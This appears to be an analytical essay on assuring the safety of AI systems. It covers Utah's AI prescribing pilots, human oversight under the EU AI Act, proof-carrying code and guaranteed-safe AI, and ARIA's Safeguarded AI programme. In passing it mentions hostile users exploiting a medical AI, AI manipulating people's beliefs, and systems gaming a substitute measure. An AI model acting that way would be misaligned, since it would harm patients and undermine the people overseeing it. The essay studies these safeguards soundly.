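Utah can accept much weaker evidence for acne treatments because a wrong skin cream usually does little harm. By the first section's reasoning, a 3% error rate is acceptable without further checks if a mistake does less than about 32 times as much harm as a correct prescription does good. At a 0.6% error rate, the limit is about 166 times. The harm from a cream that irritates the skin for a few weeks is probably well below both limits. The harm from a wrong decision about a blood thinner could be far above them, so the same clean record would not justify removing the physician.

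The restriction to topical treatments also excludes isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. An ordinary program can enforce a list like this by comparing each prescription with it before sending the prescription to the pharmacy. This check takes little computation and remains reliable even if a patient tricks the AI or an update makes the AI worse. The renewals pilot has a similar safeguard. Outside testers found ways a hostile user might exploit Doctronic's system, but the state reports that fixed limits prevent it from supplying controlled drugs (the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).

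*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) calls this kind of safeguard *control*, which prevents failures, and distinguishes it from *oversight*, which detects them or corrects them later. Without a person watching, control requires somebody to define in advance what the system may do. This is manageable for fuel pumps and acne creams but much harder for an agent running a café, as Mona's order of eggs showed.

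A list of safe medicines does not limit the harm from missing something. If a patient's rash is an early sign of lupus, a mild cream won't do much damage, but the patient may wait months before seeing a doctor. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's licensing board, said of renewals that he often finds patients' medical situation has changed when he sees them after six months. A rule that sends patients to a doctor if they have not improved after eight weeks would also limit the harm from missing something.

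Limiting an AI system's task also makes its track record more relevant. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulators should approve an AI system for a particular use, because its ability can vary sharply between similar tasks. It cites an experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one managerial problem correctly. On this view, five hundred good acne prescriptions would justify very little trust in the same system's treatment of eczema.

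### Legal duties and follow-up

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in many medical devices. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits, watching for signs of trouble, overriding or ignoring its output, and stopping it. Those people must also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

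The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so reviewing a sample could be enough if it amounts to effective oversight. These duties haven't started yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, which included many medical devices when the Act passed in 2024.

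Manheim and Homewood criticize the Act for assuming that oversight works without giving evidence or defining it clearly. They warn that a person whose job is to approve a computer's decisions may barely check them. The same could happen in Utah's first stage. A physician who has approved 99 sensible prescriptions in a row may read the hundredth less carefully, and the record would not show the difference. The state could plant a few wrong prescriptions to estimate the share of mistakes the physician catches, as programmers plant bugs to measure their tests. It would intercept any approved ones before they reached a pharmacy.

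Follow-up after approval is often weak. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of documents for AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 9.0% of the documents contained a study designed in advance to track the device's performance in use. Some manufacturers may have monitored their devices without describing it in those documents, but regulators seldom had a published plan to judge later results against.

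On paper, Utah's pilots do better. Doctronic must send the state monthly reports that include complaints and any harm it learns of, and the state can end the agreement at any time. For Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids terms of service that limit the company's liability for physical or medical harm. This closes a gap in the earlier pilot, where the *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers found that Doctronic's terms capped damages and sent disputes to private arbitration. Liability gives a company a reason to find mistakes its reviewers miss, if patients can trace an injury to the prescription.

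A physician reading the record can judge whether a prescription was a sensible choice, but not what happened to the patient afterward, such as whether a cream caused a reaction two weeks later. Nolla could ask each patient about reactions after a month or two. If 500 patients replied and none had suffered a serious reaction, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of such reactions among patients like those who replied. That bound would include reactions caused by mistakes a physician would have missed.

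## The proposal to refuse any output without a safety proof

One proposal is to refuse every AI output that comes without a safety guarantee the user can check. This is much stricter than the practice in Utah, where patients use an AI system's prescriptions while evidence about its mistakes is still coming in. Programmers worked out how to enforce such a rule for ordinary software in the 1990s.

### Code that carries its own proof

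A packet filter is a small program that picks out the messages an application needs from everything arriving over a network. It works fastest inside the core of the operating system, but a faulty or malicious filter running there could overwrite anything in memory. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, described a solution in 1997:

1. The operating system's developers publish a safety policy, for example which parts of memory a filter may read and which it may change.
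2. The filter's author supplies the code together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The operating system works out from the code what would have to be true for that code to be safe.
4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes exactly this. The filter then runs at full speed with no further checks.

The author can't pass off a proof about some other program, because the operating system derives the statement to be proved from the code it received. If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, the check will fail unless the altered code is also safe.

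Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, found that checking a network filter's safety proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds and was needed only once per filter. The filters ran about ten times as fast as those in a popular system that checked memory use while each filter ran. But the proof guarantees only that a filter follows the published policy, so a filter that threw away every message would pass.

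### Why undecidability does not rule this out

Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from this that no verifier can certify the safety of a sufficiently general AI system over all inputs. It also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that, whatever formal framework the verifier uses, some safe systems have no safety proof in that framework.

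The theorems are correct, but they limit only this policy's completeness, meaning that it will reject some safe systems. As in the dispute over programs that might never halt, the user can reject whatever comes without a proof. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers can still build provably aligned systems out of proven parts, even though no test can decide whether an arbitrary system is aligned.

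A producer can also change a program so that its safety can be proved. Suppose a program calculates where in memory to write, and nobody can prove that the result always stays within the permitted range. The producer can add a check that stops the program if the result falls outside that range, which makes the proof easy. Necula and Lee mention this option, which slows the program somewhat, but none of their filters needed it.

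### From packet filters to AI

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that the most powerful AI run only as proof-carrying code. AI could discover the algorithms and write both the code and the proof, but people would control the specification, and AI would not write the checker. One existing checker for formal mathematics has only 300 lines. Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to be too messy to verify, so AI would have to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code. Powerful chips would run only code that comes with a proof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compares this to drug regulation and proposes a ban on artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds.

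They call refusing any output without a safety proof the only path to controllable AI, partly because of Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, they argue, somebody can violate any safety property that has no proof. This is right in principle, but the proof may be far too long to write. A device with 300 bits of memory has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. Failing to find a proof is therefore weak evidence of a flaw. Their better argument is that a hostile AI system can manipulate people's beliefs and evidence but can't make a sound checker accept a false theorem. Making a checker sound also takes work, as the flaws found in Lean's kernel in 2026 show.

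*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a broader version that also accepts a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification within the model. Without a world model, the verifier could check only how outputs relate to inputs, but whether an output hurts anyone usually depends on what happens next.

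### A hospital battery

Suppose an AI system controls a hospital's battery. Every quarter of an hour it decides how much electricity to buy from the grid or sell to it, and the hospital wants to keep 200 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in reserve for emergencies. If x is the energy stored, u the amount bought (negative for a sale) and h the amount the hospital uses, the energy stored a quarter of an hour later is

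x + u − h.

| Part | For the battery |
|---|---|
| World model | The formula above. The battery can buy or sell up to 100 kWh per quarter-hour, the hospital uses at most 50, and the meter is wrong by at most 10. |
| Specification | The battery never holds less than 200 kWh. |
| Verifier | A program that checks a proof that if the battery holds at least 200 kWh now, it will also do so a quarter of an hour later. |

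If the meter reads 300 kWh, the true charge could be as low as 290. The hospital could use 50, so the AI system may sell at most 40. At a reading of 230 it has to buy at least 30, and above 360 it can sell any amount. The certificate would prove that the system stays within the limit at every possible reading, whatever the prices or the weather forecast. If it does, a battery that starts with at least 200 kWh never drops below that.

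Proving that a large neural network will never make a trade outside a set limit could be hard. But the developer can add a line of ordinary code that corrects any trade outside the limit, and then the proof doesn't depend on the network.

The certificate doesn't show that the trades make money, and it depends on assumptions that can stop being true. If the hospital installs a new scanner and uses 70 kWh in a quarter of an hour, the charge could fall to 180 kWh. The certificate guarantees that the reserve is there when the grid fails, but not after that, because the battery can't buy power in a blackout. And if a thousand hospitals used the same controller, their batteries might all sell at once and disturb the grid, even if every certificate were valid.

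Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of a faulty model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 100,000 per quarter-hour, the proof guarantees a 99.9% chance of safety over a day but only about 70% over a year, which has 35,040 quarter-hours. By the rule of three, showing that ε is that low would take about 300,000 quarter-hours, or more than eight years, without a failure of the model. Relying on the proof therefore requires evidence about the hospital, much as relying on a track record requires evidence about the AI system.

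Writing the assumptions down makes them easier to monitor. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking the world model while the system runs and switching to a trustworthy backup when the model fails. Here a program could detect usage above 50 kWh and switch to a controller that only charges the battery. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, then requiring it to pass verification again.

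### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has put £59 million into testing these ideas. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan, in which frontier AI would help to build a "gatekeeper" that allowed an autonomous system to act only within proven limits. The programme aimed to refute three claims: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that provably safe systems would be too expensive to compete, and that nobody would use them. To refute the third, it wanted an organisation to run such a system in production.

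ARIA funded 22 teams to work on the theory. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine more would work on applications. But in November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part just before the deadline for proposals. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have the required abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped the second phase of applications to physical systems, for which ARIA (2024) had planned £8.4 million.

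Ammann's new plan, set out in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, moves the £18 million into tools for writing and checking formal proofs with AI. Ammann concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications are now in cybersecurity, where ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight projects with a combined £22 million. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified software, including the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of which was a manned helicopter.

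Ammann still hopes to apply the proposal to power grids later. The hospital could write down a simple limit for its battery, but that may not be possible for a neural network that keeps a whole grid stable. An AI system could instead search for a *Lyapunov function*, which gives every state of the grid a number, like a height in a valley. If each step the network takes lowers the number, the grid settles back towards normal after a disturbance. Checking the function is much easier than finding it, which can be very hard.

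The programme runs until the end of 2027 and has not yet announced a gatekeeper in production. The work that ARIA's programme page describes in most detail is preparatory. A team studying medicine supplies interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, modelled their processes mathematically, and is now developing tools with industrial partners. Turning to cybersecurity is sensible because engineers can model a computer far more exactly than a hospital, but success there would do little to answer the original doubts about specifying safety in the physical world.

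### Can anyone write the model and the specification?

Many critics accept the logic but doubt that anyone can supply a good enough model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that we have nothing like a complete set of rules for physics, chemistry or biology, and that data about starting conditions would be too inaccurate for strong guarantees. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* says one proposal involving biology would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a revision of physics could make a proof irrelevant.

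The worry about physics is the easiest to answer. Dalrymple and colleagues note that current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions. They acknowledge a more serious gap: even with a perfect theory of physics, no one could tell whether a molecule is toxic without detailed facts about human cells.

The proposal is to model people by allowing a whole range of behaviour without predicting which will occur. The battery's model, for example, lets the hospital use anything from 0 to 50 kWh. Even if the hospital normally uses 20 kWh, the AI system must hold back another 30 kWh that it could usually have sold. This approach works when a few numbers can capture everything people might do. It fails for a chatbot that gives medical advice, because almost no useful advice is provably harmless if the model lets patients respond in any way.

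Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. But a safety proof needs a model that covers everything relevant that could go wrong, in a form that people can audit, while an attacker only needs one good enough for a single plan to work.

The specification can miss a harm even if the model is perfect. "Never give harmful advice" has no agreed formal definition, and an AI system that optimises hard for a substitute measure may satisfy that measure while causing the harm it was meant to prevent. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that nearly every approach to AI safety needs some statement of what the system should do. A public specification at least lets outsiders object to it, and AI can help by finding cases that two proposed versions treat differently. Both help,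 but somebody still has to notice what is missing. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions.

Dalrymple and colleagues' most general reply is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model only makes them explicit. That is a good answer to the objection that imperfect models make proofs worthless. It doesn't show that people should refuse every output without a proof, since other evidence may be good enough for a low-risk task. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves recommend a mixture of methods, including ordinary testing.

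### What refusal costs

A company that refuses unproved outputs may lose to one that doesn't. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* thinks verified tools cannot compete as a substitute for generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that much of the cost comes only once, because later systems can reuse the specifications and verification methods. In its original plan, ARIA estimated that if safe development took less than 15 years and meanwhile yielded more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI, each competitor could rationally choose it as long as the others did too. ARIA has since lost confidence in international agreement, which makes this look optimistic. Refusal is more practical as a rule for particular systems, such as the controls of a dam, whose owners can enforce it without waiting for anyone else.

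Refusing an AI system's work also usually means that people do the work instead, and nobody has proved their work safe either. Tegmark and Omohundro recount that for 15 years the code guarding against an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. Electricity grids are a more ordinary example. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* reports that the lack of safety guarantees has kept operators from adopting AI to coordinate small devices on the grid. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, the people in charge don't know in detail how close they are to a blackout, so they keep extra fossil-fuel plants ready. Britain's grid spends more than £3 billion a year on balancing supply and demand. AI could save only part of this, but refusing to use it means giving up that saving.

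The first section's calculation treated refusal as worth zero. Suppose instead that a person does the refused task, with error rate h and an extra cost of k. If the AI system's error rate is e, a correct result is worth 1 and a wrong one loses L, then using the AI system is better by

(h − e)(1 + L) + k.

If the AI system makes fewer mistakes than the person, this is positive however large L is, so high stakes alone are no reason to prefer the person.

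The formula assumes that both kinds of mistake do equal harm. Say the person is wrong 1% of the time, the AI system is wrong 0.5% of the time, and each of the person's mistakes does 50 units of harm. Ignoring k, the person's work is worth 0.49 per task on average. The AI system's work is worth 0.745 if its mistakes also do 50 units of harm each, but only 0.245 if they do 150. Its mistakes might well do more harm, because one person's mistake affects one hospital, while a fault in a widely used controller could affect a thousand on the same day. People have also had decades to learn how human operators fail, and much less time with any AI system.

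Refusal is most attractive when a simple, proven alternative can take over. A hospital that rejects an AI controller can use a program that keeps its battery charged, which protects the reserve but gives up the income from trading. But a patient who can't get medical advice from an AI system may have to wait weeks for a doctor, whose advice won't come with a proof either.
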